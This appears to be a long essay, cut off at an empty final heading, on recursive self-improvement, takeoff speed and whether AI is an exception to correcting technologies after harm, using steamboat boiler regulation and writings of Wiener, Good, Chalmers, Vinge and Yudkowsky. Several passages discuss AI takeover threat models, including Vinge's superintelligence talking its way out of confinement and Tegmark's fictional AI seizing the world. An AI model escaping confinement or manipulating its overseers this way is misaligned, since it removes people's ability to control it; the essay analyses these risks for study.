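# Recursive self-improvement and the speed of AI progress as reasons to treat AI as an exception among technologies

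## How earlier inventions were made safe, and what an exception for AI claims

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do some or all of the work of producing more capable AI systems, which then do that work better. The British statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965 and concluded that the first machine to surpass human intellect would be the last invention people needed to make. Researchers have argued ever since about whether the process would speed up or fade, and whether one project or many would carry it out.

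Recursive self-improvement is one of the main reasons for treating AI as an exception among technologies. People who hold this view, the AI exception, think society should generally welcome inventions and correct their harms as they appear. They think this policy is unsafe for AI because a technology that can improve itself could advance faster than people can investigate accidents and make rules in response.

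The usual case for welcoming inventions is that society has a long record of fixing the problems they cause. After a new machine hurts people, engineers, insurers, courts and legislators gradually work out how to respond. This process is called social adaptation, and the response lag is the time between the first clear harm or warning and an effective correction. Steam boilers in the United States are a good test case because historians have estimated the deaths year by year and disagree about what reduced them.

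### The steam boiler, 1816 to 1915

On 9 June 1816 the boiler of the steamboat Washington blew up near Marietta, Ohio, the first deadly explosion of its kind according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that steamboat explosions had killed some 3,270 people in the United States by 1848. Congress acted only after disasters, and not after all of them. When the Aetna exploded in New York harbour in 1824, killing 13, a bill for an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers failed soon after leaving committee. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826 and other western states followed, but a state could regulate only travel within its own borders. After the Helen McGregor blew up near Memphis in 1830, killing about 60, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia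 society for the mechanical arts, to find out why boilers burst. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research.

At that point nobody knew why boilers exploded. One popular theory was that water inside the boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded. The Institute's team disproved this theory in experiments between 1831 and 1836, some of which involved blowing up test boilers in a quarry. The team also showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure, and that injecting water into a boiler full of hot steam lowered the pressure, although many had believed it caused a fatal surge. Few people on the rivers read any of this. The Institute's report had a separate printing of 500 copies, and the findings reached a wide public only in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in a report with a print run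 of 10,000.

In April 1838 the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151, and Congress passed the first federal safety regulation that year. Under the act (text on GovInfo), judges appointed "skilled and competent" inspectors with no interest in the manufacture of engines or boilers. But the act gave them no criteria for an inspection, and their only income was the five-dollar fee the boat's owner paid for each one. Inspectors went on to issue perfunctory and fraudulent certificates. The act also made an explosion prima facie evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued and few owners had money to pay them. Langlois and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the act on explosions or deaths.

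The second act, of 1852, was much stricter. Inspectors now had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They could license engineers and pilots and order repairs at any time. Boats had to carry a safety valve in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it. Nine supervising inspectors headed the system (Stein 1992, *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*). An encyclopedia entry, *Steamboat Act of 1852*, reports that seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the act. That figure is hard to reconcile with the yearly rates in Langlois's series for the western rivers, which imply fewer than 400 deaths in 1851 and 1852 together, unless many of the deaths occurred on other waters.

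Did the law make the boats safe? Only in part. The rate of explosions on the western rivers had been falling since the 1820s:

| Period | Explosions per million person-miles (mean of yearly rates) |
|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 0.044 |
| 1848–1852 | 0.008 |
| 1853–1860 | 0.002 |

Most of the fall came before the effective law. Langlois and colleagues credit small improvements in design and workmanship, and perhaps a shift towards fewer owners per boat, which gave each owner more reason to supervise the crew. An independent feed pump, the "doctor", mattered a good deal in the years before 1852. Early feed pumps ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat stopped, so the boiler's water level sank at the dock while the fire kept burning, and most explosions happened at or near docks. The doctor solved this problem by supplying water even when the boat was stopped.

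The figures still show an effect of the act. Had the earlier trend continued, the explosion rate would have been over four times the actual rate in 1853, but less than twice the actual rate by 1860. This suggests that Congress brought forward by some years a level of safety that river travel was already approaching. The break in the trend is not sharp, since the statistical test is also significant when the change is dated to 1854 or 1856. The Treasury also introduced a patent safety guard under the act, but *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) treats the device as a failure of the new inspection service.

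Regulation of boilers on land came later. According to *Engineering History*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), no state had a legal code for boilers in the nineteenth century. In March 1905, an old back-up boiler at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shot up through three floors and the roof, and 58 people died. According to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*, Massachusetts set up a five-man board, which published its boiler laws in 1908. ASME's national code followed in 1915 as a 114-page book, which ASME says has since grown to 28 volumes.

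How long the response took depends on what counts as the correction. The first federal law came 22 years after the Washington exploded, the first effective law came after 36 years, and the engineers' code came after 99. Anyone who uses boilers to show that societies respond slowly should acknowledge that the mechanics responded faster than Congress. But the mechanics also needed decades, and they learned from repeated boiler explosions.

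### Trial and error, and the conditions it needs

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, defended this way of learning as a general policy. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), he responded to the reactor accident at Three Mile Island days earlier. He attacked the demand that nobody should try a technology without a guarantee against mistakes. "Certainly the steam engine would never have survived such a test," he wrote.

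Wildavsky had other objections to caution besides its expense. The first models of anything are unreliable, and later ones improve by learning from them, so fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected. Proving that no harm will occur means ruling out an endless supply of hypothetical harms. Only large organisations can afford to do that, so small ones drop out and variety declines. A society that has spent its resources on prevention also has less left to respond with when something unforeseen happens. He called the attempt to stop harms in advance "anticipation" and the capacity to overcome them after they occur "resilience", and he wanted a balance tilted towards resilience. By 1988, in *Searching for Safety*, he had developed this into a full theory that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm but usually does better by learning from error.

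*The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) describes a situation so precarious that the slightest error could spread through a whole system and end in catastrophe. It concedes that people in that situation would have to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Trial and error therefore requires, first, that a society can survive its mistakes. The society must also be able to see them and have enough time to act before the same mistake recurs on a larger scale.

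Steamboats met all these conditions. An explosion killed people aboard and on the wharf but left the other boats running, and nobody could overlook it. The average boat on the western rivers was a little over three years old, so a better pump or boiler head could reach much of the fleet within a few seasons.

Some writers think AI meets these conditions too. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, applies Wildavsky's ideas to AI, arguing that nobody can choose safety in advance, that people have to search for it, and that this search cannot be separated from progress in AI. It even treats open-source AI as a cornerstone of safety, reasoning that a system whose parts never face risks becomes unable to adapt to new dangers. This is a good argument for any AI whose failures stay small and visible, but people who treat AI as an exception dispute that AI's failures will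 stay that way.

### Friends of technology who make an exception

Many people who would treat AI as an exception do not oppose technology in general. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, told PRI (2017), "I don’t think we should try to stop technology," and credited it with every improvement on life in the Stone Age. He described how people have usually learned from mistakes, inventing fire and then the fire extinguisher, cars and then the seat belt, but he called this "a terrible strategy" for nuclear weapons and superhuman AI. In *Life 3.0* (2017), he argues that as technologies grow more powerful, they must reach a point where a single accident does enough damage to outweigh all their benefits, and that from then on "we should rely less on the trial-and-error approach to safety engineering".

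Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published the essay *My techno-optimism* in November 2023. Fortune (2023) presented it as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, much of which Buterin endorsed. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) reproduces passages in which Buterin says that the measurable good from technology far outweighs the bad and that even a decade of delay does enormous harm. He is "very uneasy about arguments to slow down technology or human progress". But he calls AI "fundamentally different from other tech", because he sees it as a new type of mind that could overtake human faculties and become "the new apex species on the planet".

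The question became a personal crisis for Michael Nielsen, a scientist who had worked on AI and written a book on neural networks. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) worries that science in general keeps putting more destructive power into the hands of small groups. But he says he would probably leave that worry to later generations if artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, were not on the horizon. He writes that humans have so far "done surprisingly well addressing the problems created by science and technology", but he doubts this will last if superintelligence makes new problems arrive faster. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's 1955 question, "Can we produce the required adjustments with the necessary speed?"

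Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and a former technology journalist, likewise says he came to his fear reluctantly. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) begins his account with his lifelong fascination with technology.

These writers agree more about whether AI is an exception than about why. Tegmark's passage is about how large a single accident could be, and Buterin's is mainly about what kind of thing AI is. Nielsen relies on the pace of progress more than the others do, but his concern is partly with dangerous discoveries in biology or physics that AI would speed up. Someone could therefore reject everything that follows about self-improvement and still have reasons to treat AI with special care.

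### The argument from speed

Put as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Societies have made past inventions safe mostly by correcting them after they did harm.
2. Correction of this kind takes years, and often decades.
3. AI systems that improve AI could pass from harmless to uncontrollable in less time than that.
4. So the usual policy, to welcome an invention and correct it later, fails for AI.

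The third premise concerns takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A hard takeoff lasts hours to months, too short for anyone outside to correct it. A gradual takeoff has no sudden jumps, though it may still be fast by historical standards. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in capability driven by recursive self-improvement. Tegmark places the threshold at the point where machines can design AI. Until then, human effort sets the pace, and afterward machines improve machines. His book opens with a fictional system that rewrites itself four times in five hours and ends up better than people at programming AI. Within three days it reads and writes as people do, and over some months it takes over the world.

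Premise 1 is true of boilers and many other inventions, but it has exceptions. Societies regulated nuclear reactors before there had been a string of meltdowns, and Tegmark uses this as a precedent, noting that people already spend more on reactor safety than on mousetrap safety. The economist Robin Hanson disputes the example in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a review on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In Hanson's view, excessive precaution arguably killed nuclear power, and he sees no general trend towards needing more precaution. He also notes that Tegmark's claim about AI, that it could kill everyone the first time something goes wrong, goes much further than any claim he makes about reactors. A claim so far beyond past experience needs its own argument, and Hanson finds little in the book beyond Tegmark's suspicion that there is a simple and powerful design still to be found.

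History seems to support premise 2, but the lag isn't fixed. People could prepare before the harm occurs, and AI might help them respond faster. Nielsen proposes speeding up safety along with capability, which he calls "coceleration". Premise 3 therefore depends on how fast AI advances relative to how fast safety does, and a forecast of AI progress gives only the first speed.

The argument also needs two assumptions that its premises leave out. The first is that smaller accidents along the way will not teach people enough, because if they did, the response could begin long before the dangerous stage. The second is that the final harm cannot be undone. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *The technology bucket error* thinks this second assumption gives the argument much of its force. Someone might give AI a 90 per cent chance of a wonderful outcome and still find the other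 10 per cent far too high, because the stakes are so large and changing course would be so difficult.

### Three meanings of speed

"Too fast" can mean at least three things, and people on both sides of the debate switch between them. It can mean a high rate of progress, so that a decade's worth of change arrives in a year. It can mean a sudden jump, where AI goes from weak to overwhelming within a month. Or it can mean concentrated, or local, progress, where one project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world, as opposed to diffuse progress, where many actors advance together and trade improvements.

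Steamboats show that a technology's growth can be rapid but also smooth and diffuse. Passenger traffic on the western rivers grew more than sixtyfold between 1825 and 1860, doubling about every six years, while Congress took decades to find a law that worked. Yet the machinery improved in tiny steps, such as machining a shaft to hundredths of an inch instead of sixteenths, and most boats belonged to small groups of partners. Travel became safer per mile throughout this period. It helped that a single explosion could sink only a boat or two, however many boats there were.

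Each of the three threatens trial and error in a different way. A high rate of progress leaves little time for correction, even when everyone can see the trouble coming. A jump removes the warning, and it can come after years of slow progress. Concentration matters most for survival, because if one system gets far enough ahead, nobody else can contain its mistakes.

Tegmark lists a fast takeoff and a "unipolar outcome", in which a single entity controls the Earth, as separate features of his scenarios, and says it is a major controversy whether either is likely. He thinks a fast takeoff makes a unipolar outcome easier because rivals have no time to copy the leader's technology, whereas over decades they would catch up. Hanson also separates the two when he summarizes history, saying that technology has mostly advanced without huge surprising leaps and that teams have usually had only modest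 leads over other teams. Both of his observations could hold for AI while the whole field, with no leader far in front, moves faster than legislators and engineers can correct its errors. Premise 3 could then still be true without a hard takeoff or a single winner.

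## The last invention, from Wiener and Good to Vinge, 1960 to 1993

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, argued in *Science* in May 1960 that a machine does not have to improve itself to be too fast to correct. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputed the common saying that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it, which people took to mean that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. Wiener's counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

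Wiener granted that people could probably understand any machine they built "sooner or later". He worried that they might understand it years after it had finished its task, so that their criticism would be "ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared this to a driver whose car hits the wall before he can react to seeing it. An off switch doesn't solve this, because people also have to know when to use it. Wiener compared people without that knowledge to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but send back no information about the body's position, so they can't stand up.

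This argument is about how fast a machine acts, not how fast the technology advances, and by itself it doesn't show that trial and error fails. One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Later owners will learn from his mistake and watch their inventory, much as shipowners learned to keep water in their boilers. The argument is stronger when the action is irrevocable as well as fast, as in Wiener's example of nuclear war. He thought armies might well use learning machines to decide when to launch. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, since enough of them to teach it would probably have wiped out humanity first. It would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win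 on points while the country was destroyed.

So Wiener had already described a technology that people could not make safe by correcting it after it did harm. His argument did not depend on machines being more intelligent than people, and he expected the brain to stay ahead of machines at some level for a long time.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good was more concerned with how fast the machines would improve. In a December 1958 lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) said that once someone had built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it could start designing a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) explained that by "explosive" he meant progress far faster than any science had ever seen.

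The version usually quoted is a single paragraph in Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a long paper about neurons, memory and meaning. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

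In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explains why a machine that designs better than people should be able to design something better than itself. If people designed the first machine, then it is among the things people can design. A better designer can produce something better than the best that people can design, and so better than the first machine. The same reasoning applies to each machine that follows.

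This gives a sequence of better and better machines, but an explosion also requires the improvements to be large enough and to come quickly enough. In his paragraph, Good doesn't specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes. The machines could keep improving forever without passing some ceiling, or each could need twenty years to design the next, so "unquestionably" is much too strong a word for his conclusion.

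Good's definition compares the machine with any one man, but large teams design computers, so a machine could be far better than the best engineer and still not match an industry. Good addressed this in 1962, arguing that human committees are slowed by having to communicate through speech, whereas machines could exchange information so quickly that several of them would in effect be one.

Good was also more careful about limits in 1962 than he was three years later. He considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and whether a brain with too many neurons might become "mentally unbalanced", just as a business or a country can be too large to organise. He thought the odds were against a ceiling. An editor of the volume added in brackets that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them.

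The 1965 paper does contain one reason to expect AI to pass quickly from human level to something far beyond it, which is a guess about cost. Good agreed with critics that nobody would pay for a machine with only ordinary human abilities, since producing people is cheaper. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build such a machine could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. In 1962 he had similarly suggested that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine like a human baby would then cost many times more, but one like the baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. If he was right, AI would not stay at human level for long, but nobody in the 1960s could have checked his guess.

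### Docility, and Good's change of mind

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many people leave out the condition, including Chalmers, whose quotation stops at "make". In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book about the dangers of AI, the writer and filmmaker James Barrat complains that people almost always omit this condition and the opening sentence of Good's paper.

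The proviso turns a prediction that machines will take over the work of inventing into a claim that people can stop inventing only if the machine cooperates. It is also awkward, because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, and so would have to trust its advice before they could control it.

Nevertheless, Good was an optimist in 1965. The opening sentence that Barrat wants restored is "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat thinks Good had the arms race, pollution and war in mind. He also thinks Good's experience at Bletchley Park, where early computers helped break German codes, had shown him that machines could save the world. Someone had estimated the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at 100,000 million pounds, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million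 times as much, or one "megakeynes", since it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He added that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might instead become redundant.

Good therefore originally saw the intelligence explosion as a reason to hurry. If human survival depends on the machine, every year of delay is dangerous, and the faster the machine improves once it is built, the better. People who treat AI as an exception among technologies accept much the same mechanism but draw the opposite conclusion. They differ from Good in 1965 mostly over how likely the machine is to be docile and how much danger the world is in without it.

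Good later became more pessimistic. In the abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he emphasised both the promise and the dangers of the machine and suggested that someone start an association to deal with the dangers. The IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, and according to Barrat, he wrote a short third-person autobiography for the occasion, which nobody read out at the ceremony. In it he recalled his sentence about the survival of man and said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He wrote of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings," and thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

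Barrat got the document from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for about thirty years, who had first told Barrat from memory that Good had changed his mind. The document is a few playful sentences that Good wrote in old age, and it contains no new analysis of the explosion. It does give competition between countries as the reason for the change. In 1962 Good had imagined the first American and Soviet machines meeting at a summit and deciding to merge into one, preferably under United Nations control. By 1998 he seems to have lost this confidence, but nothing in the passage Barrat quotes suggests that he expected the explosion to be any faster or slower than before.

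### The premise Good left unstated

What would someone have to deny in order to reject Good's argument? Chalmers rewrote it to make this clear. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

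1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

Every line is qualified with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go ahead. The qualification fills a small gap in Good's argument, where he inferred what would happen from what the machine could design.

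Chalmers bases his claim that people will create AI mainly on brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave intelligently. He also argues from evolution, which produced intelligence without a designer, but he later gave this argument a secondary role. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that anyone who asks how hard it is to produce intelligence must live on a planet where evolution succeeded, however unlikely that was, so its success is weaker evidence about the difficulty than it seems. Chalmers's step from AI to AI+ requires only that people can improve some method of building AI a little further once it has produced human-level AI.

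The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's explosion, and Chalmers supplies the premise that Good left unstated. His "proportionality thesis" holds that a gain in intelligence yields a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. If this is true, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers can design a successor about 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and the gains compound. The gains don't compound if the difficulty of designing intelligence grows faster than the designers' intelligence.

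Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, pressed this point. Suppose the first improvement is worth 10 units of intelligence, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would, but none gets more than 20 units above the starting point. In a reply to 26 commentaries, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out because they require each machine to exceed the one before by at least some fixed amount, δ. After n steps the total gain is at least nδ, which passes any level if n is large enough.

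That answers McDermott's formal point, but it leaves open whether each machine can build a successor that is better by δ, which a definition can't settle. Chalmers himself says one may doubt this, and he relies on the proportionality thesis to support it. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions in Chalmers's defence are undersupported, and economists have since built models of when such gains compound and when they fade.

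The argument's other weak point, at least as a reason to treat AI as an exception, is its timescale. Chalmers defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon" as within decades. He says "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps, but he chose the cautious reading because his conclusion is interesting enough without a tighter one. On that reading, his argument could be sound and still leave people decades to respond at each stage. Americans took 36 years from the first deadly steamboat explosion to pass an effective federal law, which is slow but within the same order of magnitude. The argument for superintelligence therefore does not yet show that correction would come too late.

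A separate argument, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985, does produce a short timescale. Chalmers calls its conclusion a "speed explosion". Suppose designers double the speed of computers with every two years of work, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so within four years the speed would pass every finite limit. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would stop the process before then, though possibly at speeds far beyond a human brain's. The arithmetic also assumes that thinking is the only slow part of the work. If a chip factory takes a year to build, faster designers would still have to wait for it.

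### What Vinge added

Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer, added dates and pessimism to the argument. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a March 1993 symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would soon create intelligence greater than human. He called this event "the Singularity" because existing ways of predicting the future would stop working at that point.

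Vinge argued for fast progress by comparing thought with evolution. Animals adapt to problems and sometimes solve them, but often no faster than natural selection allows, which tests changes on real animals. People can run "what if's" in their heads and discard the bad ideas, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought a machine that could run such simulations at much higher speed would be as great a departure from the human past as people are from the lower animals.

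I think Vinge's comparison gives the best intuition in these early texts for why the future rate of progress might be nothing like the past rate. A long record of slow, steady progress under natural selection would not have warned anyone what human foresight could do. But a mental simulation saves time only if it is accurate. Reasoning alone led many people to the hydrogen theory of boiler explosions, and it took experiments to disprove it. A faster thinker would need fewer experiments, perhaps far fewer, but the comparison doesn't show how many would remain.

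Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave years because a colleague had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising it within thirty years. Good's forecasts had already suffered from this problem, as he guessed 1978 in one text and the twentieth century in another. Vinge's estimate relied on the steady improvement of computer hardware. If it failed, he expected that people would prove unable to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, and that performance curves would start to level off in the early 2000s. He also wrote of a post-human era arriving within a month or two of the first such machine, or even a day or two, though he acknowledged that he had only analogies to support this.

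Vinge also thought that Good had stopped short of the most disturbing consequence. A machine like Good's would not be a tool for people, any more than people are tools for rabbits. Vinge did not believe that anyone could confine it, either. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He was sure that, over years of their own time, the prisoners could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He thought strict built-in rules might work, but they would make the machine less able than an unrestricted rival, so competition would favour the dangerous version.

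Competition is also why he thought a ban would be futile. Even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, each advance in automation would bring such economic and military advantages that a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Vinge's argument applies to every advance along the way, so it holds even if nobody can control the final machine and building it first brings no advantage. Each advance benefits whoever makes it, including the last one before the disaster, and nobody knows beforehand which one that is.

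Vinge's argument is only about incentives. The ban he mentions comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, and he does not compare it with any real attempt by governments to restrict a weapon or a line of research. How tempted a rival is to seek an advantage also depends on how easily others can detect the work and how many actors can do it. If Vinge is right, though, his argument is a problem for people who want to treat AI as an exception as well as for those who don't. Those who want the exception can show that waiting for accidents is unsafe and still have no other policy that would work.

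### Time to adapt

Wiener, Good and Vinge all thought people might run out of time, but none of them looked at how long a legislature or an engineering profession takes to respond to a new danger. Their conclusion depends on both how fast machines improve and how fast people respond, and at most they estimated how fast machines improve.

They had some views on what would help. Wiener wanted people's understanding of their machines to advance in step with the machines' performance. He also denied that it is always better to rush ahead and use new powers as fast as science supplies them, a criticism that in 1960 applied to technology in general. Good expected the machines to do part of the adapting. In 1962 he predicted that they would cause unemployment and, by eliminating disease, overpopulation, and that they would need to make useful political and economic suggestions to compensate. People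 would still have to agree on those suggestions and carry them out, however quickly the machines produced them. Vinge looked for a safer route in tools that amplify human intelligence, but was disappointed to find that some of these proposals scared him too. He still hoped that people could influence the initial conditions, as someone might influence an avalanche by choosing where to start it.

In his 1958 lecture, Good said that a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was close to some critical size. If so, people would go from having no good machine to owning large numbers of superb ones after "only a very short transition period". He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which he expected to lengthen the transition and give people "a chance to adapt".

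The transition in this argument is short because weak machines are assumed to be useless, and Good himself soon gave a reason to doubt that. By 1962 he was describing machines well below ultraintelligence that would be "fantastically useful" for finding information, would translate languages and write uninspired poetry, and would transform research and trade. If people had such machines for years before anything stronger, they could see what goes wrong and begin to write rules. This experience would help to the extent that strong machines fail in the same ways as weak ones. Vinge doubted that there would be much warning of this kind. He expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers, who would have been adjusting a few parameters on a model whose predecessors had all been "catatonic".

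## The case for a hard takeoff, 2001 to 2014

Good and Vinge had little besides intuition for judging how long an intelligence explosion would take. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tried to give reasons. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to his writing in 2001. That year he published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a proposal for designing a benevolent mind at or above the human level. Over the next twelve years he argued that the explosion would probably be too fast for anyone to correct and would happen inside a single project.

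Yudkowsky (2008) published an early version of the argument as a chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", in an Oxford University Press volume. In a draft of it, Yudkowsky (2006) explained that the title includes "Positive" because AI might also be the solution to other threats to human survival. He treated AI as an exception among technologies, writing that it does not belong on the same graph as progress in medicine, manufacturing and energy because "Sufficiently tall skyscrapers don't potentially start doing their own engineering."

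### Improving the process that makes improvements

Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* (2008) explains what is special about self-improvement by comparing two bond investors. One owns $100 of bonds at 5 per cent a year, keeps the interest in a drawer, and has $350 after fifty years. The other buys more bonds with the interest and has about $1,147. The first investor's wealth grows by the same amount each year, while the second's grows in proportion to its size (dy/dt = my, which gives the exponential curve y = e^(mt)).

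People have used most of what they learned to learn more, so knowledge has compounded, but their brains have stayed much the same. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) pointed out that nobody could use the gains from farming, science or computers to get a larger brain, faster neurons or better low-level mental algorithms. An AI could make such improvements to itself, because its mind is software running on hardware that it can add to. Yudkowsky's favourite illustration was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human researchers produced that curve while thinking at a constant speed, and he thought it would be very odd if the curve kept its shape once the improving computers did the research.

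Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that recursive self-improvement should either stall quickly or accelerate explosively. For AI to improve at a pace people could follow, returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely. He called this narrow possibility the "soft takeoff keyhole."

Readers of the post disputed this step. One noted that the bond equation contains no keyhole, because m can take any value and a small m gives slow growth indefinitely. Another asked how Yudkowsky could call the keyhole unlikely when he also said that nobody could predict the trajectory mathematically. He answered that the timescales people can follow are a narrow band among all possible timescales, just as livable temperatures are rare in a universe that is mostly far colder or hotter. A commenter replied that AI starts inside the human band, because people do all the work of improving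 it, possibly for many years, and that even afterward it depends on a human economy for parts.

The commenter seems to be right about the early stages. In his temperature comparison, Yudkowsky treats the growth rate of AI as if it were drawn at random, but people can observe the growth rate of a system they are improving by hand. The rate might leave the human range later, when the system does most of the work itself. Yudkowsky's next comparison is about whether people would see that coming.

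### The uranium pile

A chain reaction in uranium depends on the multiplication factor, k. A training text from the International Atomic Energy Agency defines k as the number of neutrons produced in one generation divided by the number absorbed or lost. If k is below 1, each neutron leads on average to k more, those lead to k² more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1−k) neutrons, counting the first. The total is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99, and it grows without limit when k reaches 1.

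Yudkowsky's post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) retells how Enrico Fermi's team achieved a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in a squash court at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. The team had stacked 57 layers of uranium and graphite into a pile and was pulling out a neutron-absorbing rod a little at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then flattened. In mid-afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the level would not flatten. With a neutron multiplication factor of 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

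Over 10,000 generations, a k of 1.0006 multiplies a burst of neutrons about 400 times, while a k of 0.9994 reduces it to 0.25 per cent of its original size. Someone who expected 57 layers to behave much like 56 would have been badly wrong. Yudkowsky worried that AI researchers could make the same mistake. AI could give its developers a little help for years without dramatic results, and one more modest improvement could still lead to an explosion.

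The same arithmetic is also somewhat reassuring, because the total rises sharply before the pile reaches the threshold, from 10 to 100 to 1,000 as k goes from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999. Someone with the right instrument and the right theory can therefore see the threshold approaching. Fermi had both, and he calculated in advance that the pile would go critical between layers 56 and 57. Yudkowsky argued that nobody has a comparable theory of how thinking improves thinking.

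The speed of the reaction depends on when neutrons are released as well as on k. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons in Fermi's pile were released late, by the decay of fission products. Without them k would have been 0.9946, and the reaction would have died away. It could grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrived, so it took two minutes to double. If the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. A hard takeoff therefore requires AI to be what Yudkowsky called "prompt critical", able to make improvements and use them immediately. If each round of improvement has to wait for a chip factory or a long experiment, AI could be past the threshold and still improve slowly enough for someone to stop it.

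Fermi's nuclear pile shows that a small change can determine whether a process that feeds on itself fades or explodes, but it is no evidence that AI has such a threshold. Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact in 2008, and in 2013 he added a footnote saying that he intended no argument by analogy. Neutrons do the same thing in every generation, whereas a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. An AI with goals of its own might also resist attempts to control it, which uranium can't do. One reader objected that Yudkowsky was not in Fermi's position, because Fermi had a tested theory and a precise prediction. That is a fair objection to a confident forecast of a hard takeoff, but a developer who wants to take the next step and see what happens has no tested theory either.

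In 2013 Yudkowsky used k to distinguish three possible futures. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because problems get exponentially harder. If 1,000 units of mental work yield a gain equal to their natural logarithm, the gain is 6.908, and adding that to the original 1,000 units raises the next gain only to 6.915. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, and AI speeds up growth gradually across many firms and countries. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Robin Hanson. An "intelligence explosion" has a prompt k well above 1.

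### What the fossils show

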